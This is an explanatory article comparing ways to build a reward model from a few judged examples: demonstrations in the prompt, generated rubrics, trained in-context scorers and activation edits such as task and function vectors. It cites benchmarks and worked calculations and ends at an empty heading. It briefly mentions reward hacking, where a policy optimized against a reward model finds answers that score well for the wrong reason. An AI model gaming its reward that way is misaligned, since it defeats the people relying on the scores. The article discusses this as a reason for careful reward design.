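# Teaching a reward model from a few examples: demonstrations in the prompt versus edits to internal representations

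## What a reward model is and how a few examples can define one

A reward model gives an answer a score meant to reflect how well the answer meets some criterion. The criterion may be as broad as helpfulness or as narrow as whether a summary is short enough. The answers usually come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the score is used in place of the judgment of a person who would otherwise have to read them.

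Developers use these scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would pick. An optimizer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, a process that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, call "necessary but opaque". A reward model is also useful without any retraining. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes, say, 16 answers to one question and the reward model picks the best. Developers also use reward models to evaluate finished systems and, as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, to select training data. Mistakes tend to do the most harm in training, because an optimizer that runs for long enough will find answers that score well for the wrong reason, a problem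 called reward hacking.

Most reward models learn one general standard of quality from a large collection of comparisons. A hospital, a newspaper or a single user may want a different standard and have only a few judged answers to illustrate it. It is difficult to turn so few examples into a working reward model.

### Trained scorers and prompted judges

A trained scorer starts as an ordinary language model. Its builders replace the part that predicts the next word with a single linear layer that outputs a number. They then train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

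The label records which answer won but gives no scores, so some rule has to connect scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. Dividing 7.39 by the sum, 10.11, gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

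Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. The second choice changes the scores more because the model gave it a lower probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

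A reward model's criterion is fixed once training ends, so someone with a new criterion has to collect data and train again. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe this as one of the two main limitations of trained reward models. The other is that they tend to become unreliable when a policy is optimized too heavily against them.

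A prompted judge, often called LLM-as-a-judge, is a general language model prompted in words to evaluate an answer. Changing the criterion only requires changing the prompt, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the judge can evaluate one answer, two, or a whole list, and can reply with a grade, a ranking or a selection.

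Verdicts in words are coarse, but a language model can also give a finer score, because it computes a probability for every possible next word before producing one. Suppose we ask "Is this summary brief?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for one summary and 0.6 for another. Both summaries get a "Yes", but the first has a higher probability and so ranks higher. These probabilities can serve as reward scores without a new output layer.

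A prompted judge's verdict may change when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. As one remedy, Li and colleagues describe asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree.

### A few examples and too many rules

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) gives the few-shot problem a compact form. The paper starts from a small set of examples

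$$\{(p_i, r_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

where $p_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is a response to it, and the label $y_i$ records whether the response meets the criterion. The task is to judge a new response $r$ to some prompt $p$. For preference pairs, each example holds two responses and the label picks one of them. In that paper "few" means up to 130 examples; elsewhere it can mean four or eight. The person who supplies them may describe the criterion in words as well, or may leave the labels to carry it alone.

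A few preference labels alone may not identify the rule behind them. Suppose an editor who prefers brief summaries labels four pairs. In each pair, the winner has about 40 words and the loser about 150. The winners are also written in plain prose, skip the background and contain fewer figures, while the losers use bullet points. All four labels fit "prefer the shorter summary", but they also fit "prefer prose to bullet points" and "leave out the background". If a fifth pair has a 60-word summary in bullet points and a 120-word summary in prose, the first rule selects the bullet points and the second selects the prose. The four examples don't determine which rule is right.

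A single preference label is not enough to determine which difference between two answers led to the preference. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this problem attribution ambiguity in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. In their example, the preferred answer cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer than the other answer, so any of these differences could explain the label. They discuss the problem for large training sets, but it can only be worse with four pairs, because there is less chance that one pair will have some of these differences without the others.

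Suppose there are two candidate rules, and the editor follows the true one 90% of the time. If both rules pick the same winner in a pair, the editor's label is equally likely under either rule, so no number of such pairs changes the odds between them. If the rules disagree on a pair, the label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favor of the rule it matches. A second such label favoring the same rule brings the factor to 81.

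*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) builds a general theory on this kind of reasoning. It treats examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden task and shows that, for tasks the model was trained on, the error due to uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on which other task is hardest to distinguish from the true one. The theorem assumes that any two tasks generate examples with different statistics. This assumption fails for the editor's four pairs, which come from a source where brevity and plain prose always go together.

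The model's existing leaning decides the fifth pair. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured such leanings in two versions of GPT-3. In one test, the examples were positive film reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so sentiment and topic predicted the labels equally well. The researchers then tried reviews for which sentiment and topic predicted different labels, such as a positive restaurant review. Both versions strongly favored sentiment.

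They also tried to get the models to follow the less natural feature. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-tuned version followed it in 30.5% of test cases when given only the ambiguous examples. An instruction naming the feature added 24.2 points, and a short explanation after each example added 33.8. Replacing some of the examples with ones that fit only the intended feature added 21.1, which still left the model near 50%. These models are old, and current ones may well be easier to redirect, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size today. A stronger model would still face the same ambiguity in the examples.

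### Where the examples end up

The methods for using such examples differ mainly in where they put them, so it helps to know how a language model processes text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can gain information about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward block in the layer then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token or, in a trained scorer, the score.

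A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, and the activations are like the values those formulas produce when someone enters new data.

The simplest way to give a reward model examples is to put them in the prompt. Judged examples used this way are called demonstrations, and adapting to them with no outside change to weights or activations is called in-context learning. For each answer it scores, the model processes the demonstrations again or reuses a stored computation of them. Any prompted judge can work this way, and Hong and colleagues train a scorer, ICRM, specifically to take its criterion from demonstrations.

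Alternatively, the examples can go into the model's activations. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes a method, Activation RM, that runs the model on the examples beforehand, averages the outputs of its attention heads, and inserts those averages at selected heads when scoring a new answer. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. The prompt no longer contains the examples, but it still contains a written question, and the phrasing of that question can still affect the score.

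The last option is to use the examples to update the model's weights. Retraining the whole network on four pairs would be slow and would risk overfitting to their incidental features. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead updates fast weights, a small set of weights that changes at the time of use and is specific to one user or criterion. The rest of the network stays shared, and here too the examples can be removed from the prompt after the update.

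### What it means to change a prompt

Claims that a method is "sensitive to the prompt" often run together changes that call for opposite responses from a good scorer.

Rewording an instruction changes its phrasing but not its meaning, so scores should stay the same. For example, "Does this summary meet the standard for brevity?" might become "Is this summary brief enough?" It is harder to know whether two phrasings are equivalent for a model than for a reader. Tong and colleagues give the example of "please revert with the numbers". In Indian English this asks for a reply, but a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" mainly with undoing a change.

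A format change alters how the question and answer are laid out. An evaluator might show two summaries as options A and B and ask which is better, or show one and ask for "Yes" or "No". The criterion is the same, but the model must produce a different kind of output, and the prompt may no longer include the competing answer. Verdicts should agree across formats, though there is less reason to expect identical scores than after a rewording.

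Only some changes to the demonstrations should leave the model's judgments unchanged. Shuffling their order should, because the evidence stays the same, but in practice both order and label balance matter. A model may favor the label that came last or the one that is most common among the examples. Si and colleagues randomized the order and corrected for label bias before measuring anything else. Changing the labels, however, changes the evidence. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which one corrupted example contradicts the others, which tends to lower accuracy. If every label in the editor's four pairs is reversed, the pairs describe someone who likes long summaries with bullet points. A scorer whose judgments stay the same after that reversal has ignored what the editor wanted. The paper on fast weights measures this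 with the flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that change when the examples' labels are reversed. A low flip rate is a bad sign, whereas few changes after a rewording would be a good one.

### Two benchmarks

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model is correct on an item when it scores the better answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes results on RewardBench as close to saturation. A successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has four answers for most prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it.

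*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model notices small content errors and avoids being swayed by style. It covers chat, code, math and safety, and presents right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The "hard" score covers cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In one example, a correct description of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made it false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer false version scored 4.66.

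Scores have risen since, but the weakness persists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists one recent trained scorer with 8 billion parameters at 91.9% on the easy comparisons and 70.1% on the hard ones. Neither main type of reward model clearly leads overall. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the strongest trained scorer reaches 92.8% on RM-Bench and a judge-style system reaches 91.5%, but the judge leads on RewardBench 2 by 85.0 to 84.1. RewardBench and RM-Bench both test finished reward models on a general notion of quality. Researchers who use them to test a few-shot method must also choose which examples to supply, and two teams using the same benchmark may choose differently.

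## The case for putting the examples in the prompt

An editor with four labeled pairs of summaries can paste them into a prompt and have a working judge within minutes. The first advantage of this approach is that it works with any model that accepts text, including closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. To edit a model's activations or update its weights, a user needs a copy of the model to run and modify. Closed models can also be the better judges. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 reward models on pairs of good answers that differed in how well they suited a particular user. The closed model Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in all three subject areas, although it never passed 76%.

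Prompts are also easy to reuse across models. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether answers respect human rights, used models from four developers as judges and tried each with four examples, without changing any model's parameters. A steering vector doesn't transfer this way because it is specific to one network's internal layout.

The other advantage is that people can read a prompt. If the judge starts preferring the wrong summaries, the editor can look through the examples, correct a mislabeled pair and run the judge again. A colleague can check the same text a year later. But reading the prompt only shows what the model received, so all four pairs may look right to the editor while the model judges the summaries by their bullet points.

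### A judge with demonstrations, step by step

The user first sets aside some judged examples for testing and draws the demonstrations from the rest. Each demonstration contains the original prompt, the two answers and the label. The new case follows in the same layout, with the label missing:

```
Decide which summary the editor would prefer.

Example 1
Article: [text]
Summary A: [40 words, plain prose]
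Summary B: [150 words, bullet points]
Preferred: A

Example 2
...

New case
Article: [text]
Summary A: [text]
Summary B: [text]
Preferred:
```

*Codifying the Judge* (2026) uses almost the same layout for a different purpose. It shows the labeled pairs to a model, which then writes small judging programs.

The score comes from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.72 and 0.24, dividing 0.72 by their sum, 0.96, gives summary A a 75% chance of being preferred. If the same summary gets 65% when the two summaries swap positions, the average is 70%. The preferred summary should be in position A in half of the demonstrations and in position B in the other half.

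He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, used this kind of prompt to imitate individual people. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments about the helpfulness or harmlessness of chatbot answers, either preferring one answer or staying neutral. For each annotator and task, the researchers kept 40 judgments as a pool of demonstrations and tested the model on 60 others. The model first predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, then predicted which answer they preferred. The prompt for each prediction included one, two, four or eight demonstrations from that person.

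The largest gain over the same judge without demonstrations was 9.9 percentage points. A typical gain is smaller, because this was the best of many combinations of model, number of examples and type of example, each tested with a single random draw of demonstrations. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current ones.

The largest gains came from adding annotators' explanations of their choices to the demonstrations. The annotators gave these explanations aloud while watching replays of their sessions after judging. This fits the problem of the editor's four pairs, since "I didn't need the background" rules out several possible reasons for the choice that the label leaves open. Logs of what each annotator had looked at, and for how long, were easier to collect but often lowered accuracy.

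Demonstrations without reasons can do harm. In *MedUPS* (2026), which tests models on uncommon medical cases, five examples showing only the answer lowered accuracy for every open model and both frontier variants, probably because they led models that normally reason at length to answer too quickly. Diagnosis is a different task from judging preferences, and the researchers didn't try examples with reasoning, but it's worth checking whether demonstrations help a reasoning model at all.

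### Choosing the demonstrations

A user with hundreds of judged examples has to choose which ones to put in the prompt. A common method is to pick those most similar to the new case. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the dot product of two embeddings measures how similar the texts are.

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing examples by similarity alone was unreliable. It tested trained reward models that do well in English and Hindi but poorly in languages with little training data. In Bodo, for example, one model scored an unsafe answer about hotwiring cars higher (−2.45) than a safe one (−3.64). Adding the eight most similar examples to the prompt sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. For Santali, on one dataset, it cut accuracy from 61.0% to 54.7%.

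Their method, Relic, trains the system that picks the examples. For each labeled answer in the target language, it takes the 25 nearest good answers and the 25 nearest bad ones from a related language with more data. These form 625 combinations of one good and one bad example. The reward model scores the labeled answer with each combination in its prompt. If the answer is good, Relic marks the combination that gave it the highest score; if the answer is bad, it marks the one that gave the lowest. Training then minimizes

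$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\phi(a)^\top \psi(\tilde e)}}{\sum_{e} e^{\phi(a)^\top \psi(e)}}$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the embedding of the labeled answer with its prompt, $\psi(e)$ is the embedding of a combination, and $\tilde e$ is the marked one. The loss falls as the marked combination becomes the closest match.

Relic raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on translated safety data in Santali from 43.8% without examples to 67.9%. Random examples gave 45.9%, and a trained retriever that selected examples only by relevance gave 46.7%. The relevance-based retriever averaged 57.8% over four languages. Adding either the new loss or examples from related languages raised this average to about 64%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%.

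It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the reward model's use of the examples. The retriever sees the answer being scored and is trained to fetch examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. At test time, the two answers in a pair get different demonstrations, so the retriever itself may have learned to tell good answers from bad ones. Scoring both answers with the same demonstrations would help separate the two explanations. Relic also needs a bank of labeled answers in the target language, which the editor with four pairs doesn't have.

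Another approach is to choose examples that differ from each other. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) set aside a fifth of a collection of 97 stories, grouped that fifth by human scores, and used representative stories from the groups as demonstrations for a judge. For the editor, the most useful pairs are the ones where the candidate rules disagree. A search for similar examples could easily return four more pairs in which the short summary is also the one in prose.

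### Whether more examples help

Longer context windows allow prompts to include hundreds of demonstrations. In an early test, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate solutions to school math problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it repeated the task. The ratings became more consistent as the number of demonstrations grew, up to about 128.

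However, GPT-4o had written the ratings and explanations in those demonstrations, so the test measured its agreement with itself. GPT-4o also judged whether its evaluations had improved. In a second version, most of the examples showed only a problem and a solution, and adding more of these barely affected consistency. Because those examples lacked both ratings and explanations, this result doesn't show that labels need explanations.

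In a later test using human judgments, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 examples and reported only slight gains, smaller than those from a statistical correction applied to the judge's scores. The researchers tried one model on one random split of the data, citing the length and cost of the prompts, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with 80 examples.

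### From examples to written criteria

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists labeled examples and rubrics as two ways to improve a prompted judge. A rubric is a list of criteria, and several recent methods generate one from labeled examples.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) turns preference pairs into written criteria without training any model. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice. The system checks the criteria against the known preference and has the model revise them if they fail. It then selects a small set that covers as many different considerations as possible. *OpenRubrics* (2025) applies a similar check, keeping a rubric only if judgments based on it match the human labels.

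For the editor, the output might be "prefer shorter summaries" and "prefer prose to bullet points". The editor can see at once that the second rule is a coincidence in the four pairs and delete it. The automatic check wouldn't catch it, since both rules predict all four labels correctly. Being able to spot such a rule may be the best argument for working in text, because it would be hard to notice the same coincidence in a vector of several thousand numbers.

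*Open Rubric System* (2026) raises a related concern, that criteria derived from chosen and rejected answers can inherit artifacts of those labels. Its method writes criteria from the differences between two answers without using that pair's label. *CDRRM* (2026) adds that earlier methods often produce coarse, overlapping criteria. If three of five criteria amount to "be brief", a judge that adds up their scores will give brevity too much weight.

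Once written, the criteria replace the demonstrations. The template in *PReMISE* (2026) has a numbered list of criteria, the two answers and an instruction to weigh whichever criteria apply before choosing A or B. The verdict can also serve as a training signal. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives the preferred output a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) keeps adding criteria during reinforcement learning by comparing pairs of answers, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. Because the comparisons continue throughout training, this result doesn't show how good a rubric based on four human labels would be.

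Text about a user can need the same kind of conversion. Ma and colleagues added up to ten of a user's past questions, with the accompanying descriptions, to the reward model's prompt, and accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into criteria for the current question. With these criteria in the prompt, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any history. This is only indirect evidence about preference pairs, because the histories contained no judged answers and the conversion model was trained on thousands of questions with known criteria. Still, it suggests that a reward model may fail to use relevant information given in raw form in its prompt.

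### Training a scorer to read demonstrations

Trained scorers have this problem with preference pairs too. Hong and colleagues added demonstrations to the input of two existing reward models, and neither improved. With 64 demonstrations, a Bradley–Terry model fell from 70.2% to 67.8% on RM-Bench, and the other, GRM, fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. Such models are trained on one prompt and one answer at a time, so a long list of judged pairs is unlike their training data.

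ICRM trains a small base model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B, with the list of examples in its prompt. In each training case, the model sees 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 preference pairs, marked "Chosen" and "Rejected", and then a new prompt with one answer, without any instructions. The model scores the other answer separately after the same pairs, so the order of the two answers can't affect the result.

An ordinary scorer has one output, but ICRM has two for each answer: a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. Let $z$ be the probability that the person behind the demonstrations prefers answer $w$ to answer $l$. ICRM doesn't commit to a single value of $z$. It describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two quantities determine the distribution:

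$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_w-u_l)}}, \qquad \tau = \ln(1+e^{s_w}) + \ln(1+e^{s_l}) + 1$$

The mean, $\mu$, is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and the concentration, $\tau$, determines how tightly belief gathers around it. In standard notation the distribution is $\text{Beta}(\mu\tau,\,(1-\mu)\tau)$. If the mean is 70%, the estimate is little more than a guess when the concentration is 3, but a concentration of 100 rules out most values far from 70%.

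When $w$ is the answer that people actually preferred, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\psi(\mu\tau)-\psi(\tau)\big] + \lambda_N\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(\alpha_0,\beta_0)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The expression in brackets equals the average of $\ln z$ under the model's distribution, so the first term falls as the model puts more probability on high values of $z$. The second term penalizes moving away from a starting distribution, or prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Hong and colleagues use the uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, under which every value of $z$ is equally likely. The penalty's weight is $\lambda_N=\lambda/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, so it shrinks as the number of demonstrations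 grows.

The best values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ for a single pair follow from combining the two terms. Apart from a constant, the loss equals $\lambda_N$ times the KL divergence from the model's distribution to one proportional to

$$p(z)\,z^{1/\lambda_N}$$

where $p(z)$ is the prior. With a uniform prior and a weight of 0.1, this is $z^{10}$, which is the shape of $\text{Beta}(11,1)$. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match, so $\mu\tau=11$ and $(1-\mu)\tau=1$. The concentration is therefore 12 and the mean is 11/12, or about 92%.

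A standard Bayesian update from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ on one observed win gives $\text{Beta}(2,1)$, whose mean of 2/3 is the optimum at a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 counts the same win ten times, which makes the optimal utility gap $\ln 11$, or about 2.4. Widening the gap beyond that increases the loss, whereas under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a wider gap always lowers it.

Hong and colleagues present this as protection against over-optimization. The theorem assumes that the mean and concentration can vary freely for each pair, but a network computes them for all pairs with the same parameters. The theorem therefore describes the target of training, and a trained ICRM could still give high scores to bad answers that an optimizer finds. The ceiling also depends on the number of demonstrations, not their content. With $\lambda=0.1$ and 16 demonstrations, the weight is 0.00625 and the optimal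 mean rises to 161/162, or 99.4%, even if the 16 pairs repeat the same evidence.

The penalty seems to help in practice. Hong and colleagues compared ICRM with a plain Bradley–Terry scorer trained on the same demonstrations, on a measure of how well a model can trade off answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones. With 32 demonstrations, the full method scored 0.99, compared with 0.91 for ICRM without the penalty and 0.93 for the plain scorer.

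### ICRM's results on RM-Bench and in mathematics

The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent. The ICRM figures are means over four runs.

| Demonstrations | ICRM | Bradley–Terry model | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 60.5 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| 4 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 64.9 |

ICRM uses the demonstrations, and it keeps improving as their number rises past the 16 used in training. But even with 64 examples, it scores only about half a point higher than two models given none, the Bradley–Terry model (70.2%) and Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge (70.3%). That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 across ICRM's runs. With four or eight examples, which is closer to what the editor has, ICRM scores lower than both models.

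Most of the improvement is in chat, where accuracy rises from 48.2%, roughly chance, to 70.1%. Code rises from 50.2% to 55.4% and math from 58.0% to 62.1%. This pattern would make sense if a model can learn from demonstrations which style or standard to apply, but not how to find a bug. A defender of ICRM could also object that RM-Bench measures a general standard of quality, which static models have already learned. It would be fairer to test a criterion they haven't learned, and Hong and colleagues come closer to doing so with reversed and mixed labels.

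They also used ICRM as the reward in mathematics training. The demonstrations were eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, none of them to problems in the training set. To get one reward for each new solution, the researchers multiplied its utility by its confidence:

$$R = \ln(1+e^{s})\,u$$

The confidence factor is always positive, so a confident judgment makes a good solution's reward higher and a bad one's lower. The researchers call this formula a heuristic; it doesn't follow from the Bayesian model.

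The model being trained, Qwen3-1.7B, initially solved 37.2% of the 500 problems in MATH500. Training with an exact check of the final answer raised this to 50.4%. Training with a Bradley–Terry reward model raised it to 51.4%, and training with ICRM raised it to 53.8% with $\lambda=0.1$ but 50.2% with $\lambda=0.5$.

The gap between 53.8% and 51.4% is 12 problems out of 500. The sampling error on a single score of this size is about 2.2 points, so the order of the methods could change in a repeat. It's also unclear what the demonstrations contributed, because the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than the exact check without any demonstrations, and Hong and colleagues didn't train with ICRM on irrelevant or mislabeled pairs. The result still shows that a 4-billion-parameter scorer with eight examples can guide this kind of training about as well as an exact check.

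### What preference labels leave out

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask whether preference labels carry enough information for this kind of adaptation. In their model, a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or formality, and each person has their own list of weights $\theta$. For a pair of answers, let $d$ be the difference between their features, and let the label $z$ be +1 or −1 depending on which answer won.

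They then study a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention, which is simple enough to analyze. After seeing $N$ labeled pairs, it predicts the probability of a win in a new pair $d_q$ as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\, d_l^{\top} U d_q\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. In effect, the network averages the differences between winners and losers and compares that average with the new pair. The matrix $U$ comes from training on many people and stays fixed afterward.

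Sun and colleagues prove that for some people this prediction stays wrong even with unlimited demonstrations, because the average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a person's preferences. For a single feature whose difference is always +1 or −1, the average approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a person with $\theta=1$ and 0.96 for one with $\theta=4$. The second person's preference is four times as strong, but the average is only about twice as large. If $U$ is right for the first person, the model gives the second an 89% chance of choosing the favored answer, but the true chance is 98%.

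The model in this example still picks the right winner, because the theorem concerns only the probability. The paper's introduction calls adaptation from binary labels impossible even for expressive transformers, but the proof covers only a network with a fixed linear readout. Ordinary logistic regression can recover $\theta$ from the same labels if the pairs are varied enough, and a deeper transformer might learn to do something similar.

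Their remedy is to record how long each person takes to choose. In the standard model of such decisions, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference produces a fast choice. Dividing the average label by the average response time gives exactly twice the difference between the two answers' scores. This gives the network a signal proportional to preference strength, and in theory it should adapt correctly to new people.

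In simulations, the linear network trained on labels alone was 93.6% accurate for familiar kinds of people and 78.3% for a new kind. Adding response times changed these to 87.8% and 89.1%, improving accuracy for the new kind but lowering it for familiar ones. A GPT-2 model showed the same pattern. Sun and colleagues also used real data from 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 demonstrations, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5%.

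These networks received numerical features, not text, and the theory averages over several people with identical preferences. The logs that He and colleagues put in their prompts also recorded timing, and often reduced accuracy. A general language model may not be able to extract from a list of timestamps what a network trained on response times can. The editor can more easily supply a sentence explaining each choice, and the evidence for doing so is better.

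### The cost of long prompts

Every demonstration takes up space in the prompt. Suppose each of the editor's examples includes an 800-word article and two summaries, one of 40 words and one of 150. That is 990 words, or about 1,300 tokens. Four examples use about 5,000 tokens, and 64 use more than 80,000. ICRM's limit in training was 16,384 tokens, which leaves at most 256 for each of 64 pairs. For tasks with long documents, ICRM would need a longer context to fit the number of examples at which it performed best.

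The amount of computation also depends on how many answers need scores. In the mathematics training, each batch had 64 problems with eight attempts at each, so the reward model scored 512 solutions per batch. If the demonstrations are always the same and come first, the system can process them once and reuse the stored result. This avoids much of the repeated work, but the stored data takes up memory and the model still has to attend to it for each new answer. Relic loses most of this benefit because it selects different demonstrations for each answer. A written rubric of a few hundred tokens avoids most of the extra computation, if it captures what the examples were meant to show.

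## The case for editing activations

Activation editing avoids most of the extra computation that long prompts require. The user runs the model on the judged examples once, saves a few thousand of the numbers it computes, and uses them in place of the examples from then on.

Editing activations can save a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and each head works with lists of 128 numbers. To reuse a prompt, the system stores two such lists per head for every token. The editor's four pairs take up about 5,000 tokens, so storing them at two bytes per number requires 2.6 gigabytes. Many newer models share lists between heads and need several times less. An edit that replaces the outputs of 50 heads consists of 6,400 numbers, or 13 kilobytes, regardless of how many examples were used to make it.

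Editing activations can also draw on more examples than fit in a single prompt. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) worked with models that read images and text but accept only 8,192 tokens. One of them, Qwen-VL, uses 256 tokens per image, so 32 images fill its context. The researchers ran each model 100 times, with four new examples in the prompt each time, and averaged the activations over all 400 examples. They used 100 more examples to decide where to insert the averages.

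On VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, the model VILA-1.5-8B scored 28.0% without examples, 44.2% with eight examples in the prompt and 55.2% with the edit. The edit helped less on questions that require outside knowledge, where the model scored 40.6% with it and 36.5% with eight examples. Qwen-VL did no better on those questions with the edit than with four examples in the prompt. The edits used 500 examples and the prompts at most eight, so these results show that fitting in more examples helps, but not that an edit makes better use of the same examples.

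### From task vectors to function vectors

The idea of replacing examples with a vector comes from research on how in-context learning works. A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will continue with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model compresses the examples into a rule and then applies the rule to corn.

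To separate the two stages, Hendel and colleagues replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and recorded the vector of activations at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They then pasted this vector over the arrow's activations in a prompt that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the pasted vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. They called it a task vector, a term that other researchers had coined for directions in a model's weights.

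A task vector can also override the examples in a prompt. In one test, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of naming the next letter of the alphabet but inserted a vector for capitalizing letters. The model capitalized the letter 77% of the time. If an edited judge behaves the same way, the edit might override a conflicting written criterion, though the researchers tested conflicts only with examples.

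The tasks were also limited to one-token answers. That restriction would be serious for a system that writes essays, but less so for a judge that answers "Yes", which is a single token.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

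$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a$ is its average output. If the probability of $y$ rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the effect is 0.25. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built the function vector from 10 of the 448 attention heads. Adding it about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average activation of a whole layer raised accuracy only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered a lot. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

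These tests included only questions that the model could already answer with ten examples in the prompt, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. An edited judge may likewise be limited to standards it can already apply. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors also depend partly on the format of the prompt.

### Classifying from the heads directly

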